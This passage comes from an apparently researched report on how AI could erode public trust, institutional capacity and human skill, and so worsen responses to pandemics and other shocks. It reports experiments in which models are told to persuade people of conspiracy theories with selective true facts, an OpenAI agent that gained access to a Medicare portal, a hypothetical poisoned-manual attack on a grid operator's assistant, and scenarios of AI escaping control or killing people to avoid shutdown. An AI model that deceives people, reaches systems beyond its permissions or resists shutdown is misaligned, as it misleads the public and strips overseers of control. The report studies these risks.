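For the first two versions, the difference between the rise and the fall was small enough to be chance. The instruction to be accurate cut the rise by about two-thirds and left the fall almost unchanged. Some of the rise remained because the system could still select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct.

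In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues compared newer models under their developers' normal safety settings. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead and lowered belief by 14 points. A developer's choices can therefore determine whether a model spreads a false belief or corrects it.

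Some of the results favoured the truth. In the experiment with safeguards removed, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, along with an admission that the AI system had misled participants, and victims of a real campaign would usually get neither. Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by no more than 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about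 what they believe.

AI systems seem to correct false beliefs by the same means they use to promote them. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that larger drops in conspiracy belief were associated with factual argument, but not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. This fits the link that Hackenburg and colleagues found between persuasion and the number of claims. Whether the ability to persuade is a risk factor or a security factor therefore depends on who uses the system, what they instruct it to do and how many people it reaches.

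People who get used to such help may also become worse at judging evidence without it. Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether headline-image pairs were real or fake, with and without help from a chatbot. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 per cent while they used it. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 per cent lower than at the start. The sample was small, and each person judged only four new items per session, so the finding needs replication. If the decline is real, the benefit of AI correction would depend on the chatbot still being available and honest when a shock arrives.

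### Measuring trust across a population

The experiments measure how a single conversation affects one person, but the claim of erosion concerns a whole society over years. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that scale, using trained software to classify 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025 by whether the writer trusted generative AI. Trust and distrust stayed nearly balanced, with trust slightly ahead and some shifts around the release of major models. Reddit users are not a representative sample of any country, and the posts concern trust in AI itself, so the study does not show whether AI has changed the trust in health agencies, the news and other people that a pandemic response would need. More distrust of AI might even be healthy if it led people to check what chatbots tell them.

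Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* why such a change would be hard to trace. A dangerous answer from a chatbot leaves a record that someone can inspect, but a gradual change in a person's outlook may not. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a person's isolation may have led them to use an assistant rather than resulted from it. Similarly, people who distrust doctors may be more likely to ask a chatbot, so a survey showing that chatbot users trust doctors less would not prove that chatbots were responsible. An average can also hide large changes in a small group, and even a small group can matter if it is enough to keep a disease outbreak going. Li and colleagues argue that these difficulties call for better studies and are not evidence that the harm is absent.

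### Trust and outcomes in the COVID-19 pandemic

Evidence that low trust worsens a pandemic response comes from comparing countries. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infections in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using modelled estimates because official counts missed many cases. It adjusted for season, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to related viruses, then tested more than two dozen national characteristics, one at a time, for an association with fewer infections.

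Two measures of preparedness had no meaningful association with infections or with the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died. One was the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the World Health Organization launched after the West African Ebola epidemic. The other was the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness but kept both outcomes low. The designers of these measures meant them to identify gaps in a country's defences, not to predict how it would do in a particular pandemic.

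Trust did have an association with infections. Bollyky and colleagues measured trust in other people by the share of survey respondents who said that most people can be trusted, and combined two international surveys to measure trust in government. They then estimated how many infections the world would have avoided if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which ranks at about the 75th percentile:

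| | Trust in government | Trust in other people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in infections explained | 7.4% | 16.5% |
| Reduction in global infections with at least Danish levels of trust | 12.9% | 40.3% |
| 95% uncertainty interval for the reduction | 5.7–17.8% | 24.3–51.4% |

Neither kind of trust was associated with the infection-fatality ratio. This makes sense if trust affects whether people change their behaviour, which slows the spread of a virus, more than it affects how well hospitals treat the sick. Higher trust also went with higher vaccine coverage in richer countries, but vaccines can't fully explain the lower infection rates, because trust already went with fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were available.

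The estimated reductions assume that trust caused the difference in infections, which a comparison between countries cannot establish. Bollyky and colleagues say that they did not design the study to identify causes. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less inequality and corruption, and because the researchers tested each characteristic separately, the 40.3 per cent may include the effects of both. Some of the trust surveys took place after the pandemic had begun, so a poor response may have lowered trust, instead of low trust worsening the response. More than 60 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

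Other evidence addresses some of these objections. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* uses surveys from 2002 to 2018 and links higher average trust to lower COVID-19 mortality. Because the surveys predate the pandemic, it could not have lowered the trust they measured, though inequality may still explain part of the pattern. Bollyky and colleagues also cite surveys of individuals. In Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, people who trusted the government were more likely to comply with measures such as keeping their distance. Surveys in Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland during the 2009 flu pandemic linked trust in government to handwashing and vaccination.

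### From trust to a multiplier

The evidence that low trust worsens the response to a crisis is stronger than the evidence that AI lowers trust. The persuasion experiments are more rigorous than the COVID-19 studies because random assignment shows that conversations with AI caused the change in opinion. But since AI can change beliefs in either direction, the experiments don't show that it is making a society less trusting. The COVID-19 studies are only correlational, but they measure the relevant outcome, and they link lower trust to a worse response in comparisons between countries, within the United States and between individuals.

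The two bodies of evidence may also concern different kinds of trust. Fakes and persuasive chatbots seem most likely to damage trust in evidence and in the institutions that supply it. In the 177-country study, infections had a stronger association with trust in other people than with trust in government, and no statistically significant association with trust in science. None of these studies tested whether AI makes people trust each other less. It might do so indirectly, for example if people came to believe that others had fallen for propaganda and would not follow the rules.

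If Bollyky and colleagues' associations were causal, global infections were about 1.15 times as high as they would have been with Danish levels of trust in government, and about 1.68 times as high as with Danish levels of trust in other people. There are two reasons not to use these ratios as multipliers. AI would probably cause only part of so large a difference in trust. If it caused a tenth of the difference in trust between people, the ratio would be closer to 1.05. The ratios also compare numbers of infections, while the multiplier applies to the probability that a response fails.

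A small change in behaviour can have a large effect on that probability or none at all. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others without precautions, and that precautions reduce this number by 70 per cent for each person who takes them. If everyone complies, each case leads to 0.9 new cases and the outbreak dies out. If 90 per cent comply, each case leads to 1.11 and the outbreak grows. Either level of compliance would stop a less contagious virus that would otherwise infect 1.5 people per case, while neither would stop one that would infect five, though compliance would still slow it down. The same loss of trust would therefore have a multiplier close to 1 for some pandemics and a much larger one for others.

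To estimate a multiplier for this channel, researchers would first need to measure how much AI changes trust. They could survey the same people repeatedly and pay a randomly chosen group to stop using chatbots for several months. That would isolate the effect of a person's own use, but not the effects of other people's use or of fakes in the news. Comparing regions that adopt AI products at different times might capture some of those wider effects.

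Researchers would also need to know how trust affects containment. Ordinary outbreaks of measles or Ebola would give them many more events to study than pandemics do, and surveys from before each outbreak would measure trust before the response could change it. Other shocks would need their own evidence, since trust between neighbours may matter little, for example, when engineers are restoring a power grid after a cyberattack.

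## Damage to institutions

Trust makes people willing to follow advice in a crisis, but someone has to work out the advice and have the means to act on it. Health agencies, courts, regulators and local governments supply much of what a response needs, and AI could weaken each part of it in a different way:

| What institutions supply | Example in an outbreak | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
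| Staff and stocks | Nurses, laboratory workers, masks | Machine-written complaints and lawsuits use up staff time |
| Timely decisions | Closing a market before the virus leaves the city | Officials hand decisions to systems that they cannot check |
| Independent information | Results from a government laboratory | Officials depend on AI developers for facts |
| Legal authority | The power to isolate a patient | Competition between countries discourages regulation |

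A weakness in one part can make the others useless. A laboratory that identifies a virus within a day does little good if nobody has the power to isolate the patient.

### Ebola in Nigeria and in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone

On 20 July 2014 a man who had caught Ebola in Liberia flew to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and collapsed at the airport. He infected several of the people who looked after him, and the virus later reached a second city, Port Harcourt. Nigeria stopped the outbreak at 20 cases, and the World Health Organization declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October. In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone the same virus caused an epidemic:

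| Country | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20 | 8 |
| Guinea | 3,811 | 2,543 |
| Liberia | 10,675 | 4,809 |
| Sierra Leone | 14,124 | 3,956 |

The counts for the last three countries include probable and suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Nigeria already had most of what it needed to respond to Ebola. Doctors at the private hospital that admitted the traveller suspected he had the virus and refused to discharge him. A university laboratory in Lagos could test for it and did so within days. Health officials then copied the emergency operations centre they had built to eradicate polio, put its deputy manager in charge, and brought in about 40 doctors trained in epidemiology. Their teams identified 894 people who might have caught the virus and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms.

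Speed mattered because an uncontained epidemic grows exponentially. In Guinea, Ebola had probably been spreading since December 2013, but nobody identified it until March 2014. If cases doubled every three weeks, a 12-week delay would leave 16 times as many patients to isolate.

The comparison is imperfect, mainly because Nigeria had a warning. By July 2014 every health ministry in the region knew about the epidemic, whereas Guinean doctors had little reason to expect the disease. Nigeria also had to deal with a single traveller who went almost straight from an airport to a hospital, not months of unnoticed spread through villages and across borders. Senegal, with one case, and Mali, with eight, also contained the virus, so poorer countries could do it when they knew what to look for.

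Luck also played a part. The traveller went to a private hospital because doctors at public ones were on strike, and he might have infected many more people on a crowded public ward. Liberia and Sierra Leone had emerged from civil wars only about a decade earlier and had one or two doctors for every 100,000 people. They lacked response capacity, but they also had poverty, bad roads and distrust of government, and four countries are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Measured capacity may not help much either, since preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections in the 177-country COVID-19 study.

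Response capacity probably helped determine whether Ebola became an epidemic, but the comparison is not enough to estimate how much losing capacity multiplies the risk, and AI was not involved. Nigeria could respond quickly because its polio programme had experienced people it could spare. Anything that kept such people permanently busy would reduce response capacity, even if the agency lost no staff.

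### Lawsuits, complaints and comments written with AI

Chatbots make it cheap to write a lawsuit or a complaint, but somebody still has to read it. The best measurements come from US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, leaving out those that prisoners filed. They found a sharp rise in the number of people who go to court without a lawyer:

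| Measure | Before AI | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | about 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) |
| Number of such cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Docket entries per such case in its first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Sampled complaints that a detector flagged as AI-written | 1 of 800 | 18% (early 2026) |

A docket entry records a step in a case, such as a motion or an order, so the number of entries is a rough measure of a court's work. Entries per court from self-represented cases rose by 158 per cent, because there were about 1.9 times as many cases and each had, on average, about 1.4 times as many entries. The increase looks smaller next to the courts' whole workload, since total civil filings in fiscal 2025 were only 14 per cent above their earlier average. Courts also closed about the same share of self-represented cases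 within 180 days as before the pandemic, so they seem to have coped so far.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to chatbots at once, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and households were falling behind on debts and being sued when they could not afford lawyers. Federal agencies also cut back enforcement in 2025, which left people to sue on their own behalf. The debt explanation fits the data poorly, because it would mean more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers almost doubled. The enforcement cuts could explain some of the jump in 2025, but not the one in 2024.

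The critic also doubts the AI detector, because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not include legal text. But in Shah and Levy's own sample, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so it seldom mistakes human legal writing for AI text. It may still miss AI text that someone has edited.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found nearly the same rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 per cent. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the complaints it flagged as AI-written and 53.6 per cent of the others, and the flagged complaints won no more often. AI seems to help people write something that looks like a proper complaint without making it more likely to succeed, and a judge still has to read it.

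State courts, which handle nearly all US cases, may see more of this. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study that found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Lawyers use AI too, so this figure doesn't measure how many extra cases AI has produced.

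Some court filings cite rulings that do not exist. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin tracks decisions in which courts dealt with such citations in his *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), which held 1,545 cases in June 2026. An earlier count had about 712, almost all of them from 2025. The total leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, and part of its growth may come from judges checking more carefully.

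Figures from other public bodies are less complete. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports an estimate by the head of a British association of council lawyers that a typical complaint has grown from about two pages to about 20. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5 per cent above its previous peak. In Newport, Wales, the council leader reported a 90 per cent increase in valid complaints that seemed AI-assisted (Thomas, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Without a starting number, that percentage is a poor guide to workload, and staff can only guess which complaints were written with AI.

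People can also deliberately flood institutions with AI-generated submissions. An Estonian municipality had to answer hundreds of questions that appeared to be AI-generated before it could proceed with plans for wind farms, and other work stopped in the meantime. The municipality's head complained in ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions* that anyone who wanted to derail a decision could do it this way.

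Submissions can distort a decision as well as delay it. In June 2025 the agency that regulates air quality for 17 million people in southern California voted 7 to 5 against rules to cut pollution from heating. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items attract fewer than ten, according to Canary Media's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*. An advocacy software firm had organised the campaign, and its chief executive told a trade magazine that it had contacted more than half a million people. The agency asked about 175 of the senders whether they had really commented. Five replied, and three of those said they had not, Planning Magazine reported. Five replies are too few to establish what share of the comments was fake, and the agency never concluded that AI had written them. The agency still did not know how many residents opposed the rules,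 which the consultation was meant to find out.

A flood of cases reduces an office's response capacity more when the office has little slack. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a case spends in an office is proportional to 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). Suppose an office can close 100 cases a week. If it normally receives 80, a 14 per cent rise like the one in the federal courts takes arrivals to 91 and more than doubles the average time. If it normally receives 60, the same rise lengthens the average time by only about a quarter. After the rise, the busier office would also have room for only nine extra cases a week in a crisis, instead of 20.

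Governments can suspend routine duties in an emergency. In 2020, for example, Scotland extended the deadline for answering freedom-of-information requests from 20 to 60 working days. Courts cannot so easily postpone challenges to the emergency measures, such as quarantine orders. Offices also cannot set aside routine work to prepare for an emergency that nobody has noticed yet.

### Decisions that officials cannot check

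AI can help overloaded offices review AI-written documents. In a simulated court review, AI assistance cut law students' errors by up to 62 per cent on some requirements (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). British planning authorities already use AI to summarise objections. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals in England, also requires the original documents, according to *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026). Officials can then check the summaries, but only if they have time to read the originals.

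*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that officials will rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A minister or a court can question a human official about a decision, but an AI system's reasons may be too complex for people to review, and the review may itself need AI. The paper's larger concern is that people could lose all influence over the state, but an agency could lose the ability to check its own decisions long before that.

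Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how an attacker might cause harm in an electricity control room by tampering with a document that the operator's AI assistant consults, such as a technical manual. The assistant then recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it, an example of the over-reliance that psychologists call automation bias. Other tools reuse the same bad information. If the system acts by itself, it may complete the action before anyone can object.

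The scenario is hypothetical. Thapa and colleagues reviewed a large literature on AI in essential services, and they caution that the number of sources describing a danger does not show how often it occurs. They also cover uses of AI that could speed up a response, such as sorting alerts and summarising incidents. An agency that checks every recommendation may act too late, but one that checks none will repeat the system's mistakes. Checking matters more in a crisis than in ordinary work, because a system that is reliable on routine cases may never have handled a case like the new one. Thapa and colleagues recommend limits on what a system may do without approval and a manual procedure to fall back on, both of which have to be in place before the crisis starts.

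### Relying on developers for facts

An agency can test for a virus in its own laboratory, but it usually can't see inside a developer's AI systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, so for roughly three months the government's response depended on when the company chose to give notice.

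Thapa and colleagues argue that a security system should be judged mainly by the time from the start of an incident to its containment, rather than by detector accuracy. That time includes recognising the alert, interpreting it and getting approval to act. A delay of months would be ruinous in a fast-moving attack. An agent that copied itself to other networks could spread a long way in that time, much as Ebola did in Guinea.

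The Medicare case shows dependence but not erosion, because one incident cannot show whether the Australian government used to be better at learning of such incidents for itself. Organisations have long learned of some computer intrusions from outsiders, including the companies that sell them software. To show erosion, researchers would need records over several years of how long governments took to learn of AI incidents and who told them. Even then, a rising share of reports from developers might only mean that developers had become more willing to report.

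### Competition and legal authority

A government could shorten such delays by law, for example by requiring developers to report incidents within days, keep records that investigators can inspect, and shut down a system on request. Without these powers, it would have to ask developers to cooperate during a crisis. Thapa and colleagues describe overlapping and weakly enforced rules for AI in essential services, where it is often unclear whether the operator or the vendor is responsible for an incident.

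Competition may help explain why such laws come late. A government that expects strict rules to drive developers abroad or let a rival country get ahead has a reason to wait, even if every government would prefer that all of them acted. Countries competing for the same multinational companies similarly had reason to keep their corporate tax rates low, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an international plan for a minimum rate meant to limit this competition. They also suggest that a state could end up in an AI race with the company it relies on for its knowledge of the technology.

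The tax comparison is imperfect. A low tax rate costs a government revenue every year, which gives it a steady reason to agree on a minimum rate, while weak powers over AI may cause no losses until an incident occurs. Competition can also raise standards, because companies that want to sell in a large market have to meet its rules. Counting AI laws would not show which effect is stronger. An exercise that timed how long officials took to obtain a developer's records and stop one of its systems would be more informative.

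## Loss of human skill

Being able to stop an AI system is of little use if nobody can do its work afterwards. AI could reduce human skill in three ways. People may lose their skills through lack of practice when a system does the work. Novices may never acquire those skills, because the system does the simple tasks they would have learned on. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named for this problem, which it distinguishes from the deskilling of experts. People may also stop checking the system's output and miss mistakes they could have caught.

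Checking less and losing skill reinforce each other. Someone who stops checking also stops practising, and a novice who never learned the work may not know what a mistake looks like. Checking is also harder to keep up when a system rarely makes mistakes. If a system makes one mistake in every 1,000 cases, an official who reviews 50 cases a day will see about one mistake a month.

Losing a skill may do little harm in ordinary times, because the AI system is available and may do the work better than people did. But an attacker might disable the system, or a government might have to switch it off because it has escaped control. People would then have to take over when the work is hardest, with no time to relearn it. Many organisations could lose their systems at once if they rely on the same models. A hospital that loses its system can normally borrow staff from a neighbouring hospital, but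 not if that hospital has lost the same system.

### Air France 447

The best-documented case of a failed handover involves a conventional autopilot, not AI. On 31 May 2009 an Air France Airbus left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the accident from flight recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months later.

According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes during cruise. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand. The one at the controls raised the nose, and within a minute the aircraft had climbed too high for its wings to support it. It then stalled, meaning its wings lost most of their lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for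 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines worked normally throughout. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

Neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and expecting the warning. Because autopilots do the flying at cruising height, they had never acquired this skill in their daily work either, though the loss of skills they once had may also have played a part. An internal Air France safety report found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying ability.

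Lack of practice was only one of the causes. No message identified the speed readings as the problem. A guidance display vanished and reappeared several times, and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell too low, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, could set it off again. The captain had left the cockpit without formally naming a deputy. Air France had begun replacing the speed probes with a newer model only the day before the flight, and the European regulator had decided not to require the change. Better probes or a clearer warning might have saved the aircraft, just as better training might have.

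A single accident can show that safety sometimes depends on a skill that people's ordinary work no longer teaches them. It is not enough to judge whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because investigators don't see the crashes that autopilots prevent.

### Doctors working without AI

The most direct evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system.

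The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795) to 22.4 per cent (of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the fall a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other study with direct evidence on this question. It notes that the comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

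Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

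| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 past examinations) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had changed significantly.

The Norwegian result weakens the case for lasting deskilling but doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial was also small. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was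 removed, and the figures for the experienced doctors are compatible with an unaided detection rate from about 23 to 31 per cent.

The Polish comparison is more relevant to a sudden shock, because people who take over from a failed system can use only the skill they have that day. The experienced Norwegians' examinations after AI was removed came, on average, about four months later than those with AI, so they are a better guide to how well skill returns.

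Patients may still gain from the AI overall. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of examinations with AI and 46.6 per cent without it. This 12.5-point gain is about twice the 6-point loss in the Polish study. If both figures held in one hospital, the AI would have to be off for about two-thirds of examinations before patients were worse off. The comparison is rough because the two studies examined different kinds of patients. Findings also differ on which doctors benefit, since the gain was significant only among experienced doctors in Denmark and only among less experienced doctors in Norway.

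### Students and programmers

Experiments on novices are easier to randomise, and most find that people learn less when AI does the work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 in maths classes, either as a standard chatbot or as a tutor with instructions designed to protect learning. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reported that the chatbot improved performance by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had access, because they had relied too heavily on it during practice. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

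*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI helped people while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. The loss of persistence matters in a crisis, because someone who takes over from a failed system will probably not succeed at the first attempt.

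Adults learning a skill for work may also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes, and a random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI developer that supported the research, reports average scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the others. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

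The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that people need in order to check what an AI system has written. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to solve them, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
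|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

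The table suggests that AI did little harm when people kept thinking about the problem. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked better questions may have scored higher because they were more curious or more able.

The study is also a weak test of whether a generation of programmers will fail to learn their trade. It lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, and participants lacked the incentive to learn that a job would provide. Although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, more than half had been coding for at least seven years. InfoQ (2026) quotes one commentator, Tom Smykowski, who objects that the experiment measured how programmers learn something new to them, not how AI affects programmers in general. The objection is fair, but a crisis may well require people to learn something new.

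AI can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received none. Help written by human tutors did no better. Much therefore depends on how people use AI when nobody is designing the lesson. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports Anthropic's finding that many college students appear to use AI to get answers, the kind of use that did worst in the experiments.

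### Individual skill and a society's reserve

All of these studies measure individuals. A society's reserve of skill is the number of people who can do a job without AI, how well they can do it, and how quickly they can get to where others need them. Individual skill and the reserve can change independently. If most doctors lost a skill but a few thousand kept practising it, individual skill would fall while the reserve might remain adequate. The reserve could also shrink while the remaining experts stayed as good as ever.

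The length of an emergency determines whether the skill of the staff on duty or that of a reserve of experts matters more. Nobody could send for a better pilot on Air France 447, so the outcome depended on the people in the cockpit. An epidemic lasts for weeks or months, which leaves time to bring people in. Nigeria's response to Ebola in 2014 drew on about 40 doctors whom the country had already trained in epidemiology, so it didn't matter that most Nigerian doctors lacked that training. The response to a pandemic therefore depends mainly on the reserve, while a fast cyberattack on a power grid might be over before anyone but the staff on duty could act.

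AI can shrink the reserve of skilled people without making anyone less skilled, because employers need fewer specialists. Suppose a country has 3,000 specialists who each work for 30 years, so it needs 100 new ones a year to replace those who retire. If AI lets employers recruit only 50 a year, the number of specialists falls to 2,500 after ten years and 1,500 after thirty. Tests of the remaining specialists would find no loss of skill, so the shortage would become apparent only when the AI stopped working and 1,500 people had to do the work of 3,000.

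*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data would miss much of this change. Records of AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are acquiring new skills, but only in small groups. According to the paper, neither kind of evidence can settle whether AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

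The Next Web reports that companies are hiring fewer novices, which would shrink the reserve of skilled people if it continued. But companies also cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and some novices may learn the same skills elsewhere. Counting how many people in each profession pass an unaided test each year would be a better measure. The tests would need supervision, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in a second pilot with explicit warnings.

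### Better skills and more capable novices

AI might leave a society better prepared for a crisis, because people who lose a skill may gain a more useful one. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed accountants from calculation and let them work on better strategies. Most losses of this kind also do no harm in a crisis, because few emergencies require long division by hand. The losses that matter are of skills that people would need if the AI system were off and could not relearn in time.

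Skill at supervising a system may not make up for those losses. Shen and Tamkin argue that people still need to read code and find errors to oversee AI that writes it, although remembering exact syntax will matter less. A programmer who learned only to instruct the system would have a new skill, but it would not help if the system were compromised.

The other reason is that AI makes inexperienced people more capable. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which call-centre workers resolved 15 per cent more problems with an AI assistant, and report that less experienced workers tend to gain most across several occupations. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also found more growths while the AI was on. In a pandemic, when hospitals run out of specialists, an AI system might help general nurses do some of the specialists' work, which could enlarge the reserve far faster than any training programme.

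None of these studies tested novices in an emergency, and the gains are not universal. Shen and Tamkin note that among small business owners in Kenya, advice from GPT-4 improved the results of strong performers and worsened those of weak ones. The gains may also depend on continued access to AI. In another study they cite, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after losing access.

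Whether AI helps or harms the response to a shock depends on how likely the AI is to keep working through it. Suppose that in a society without AI, where people are practised, the response fails 20 per cent of the time. With AI, it fails 15 per cent of the time if the system keeps working, and 35 per cent of the time if people who have lost practice must take over. On these invented numbers, the society with AI is worse off only if the system is unavailable in more than a quarter of shocks.

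A pandemic would usually leave computers running. If AI were unavailable in 5 per cent of pandemics, the response would fail 16 per cent of the time, a multiplier of 0.8. But after a loss of control over AI, stopping the dangerous system may mean switching off many others that people rely on. If AI were unavailable in 75 per cent of such cases, the response would fail 30 per cent of the time, a multiplier of 1.5. Loss of skill could therefore do the most damage in a loss of control, the shock that accounts for most of the risk in the earlier worked example.

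## How slow damage and a sudden shock combine

The worked example treated erosion as a single condition that raises the chance of a failed response by a fixed ratio. Damage to knowledge, institutions and skill would more likely occur together, and one kind can cause another. For instance, a health agency that loses its experienced staff makes more mistakes, which reduce public trust in it. The combined effect could be larger than the separate effects suggest, or smaller if people notice the damage and repair it. The accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment, the two theories that link slow AI harms to an existential catastrophe, differ on whether the catastrophe requires a shock.

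### The accumulative hypothesis

Most writing about AI and extinction describes an abrupt event. In the best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, either to stop them switching it off or to use their bodies as material. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Kasirzadeh calls this kind of account the decisive hypothesis, quoting Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

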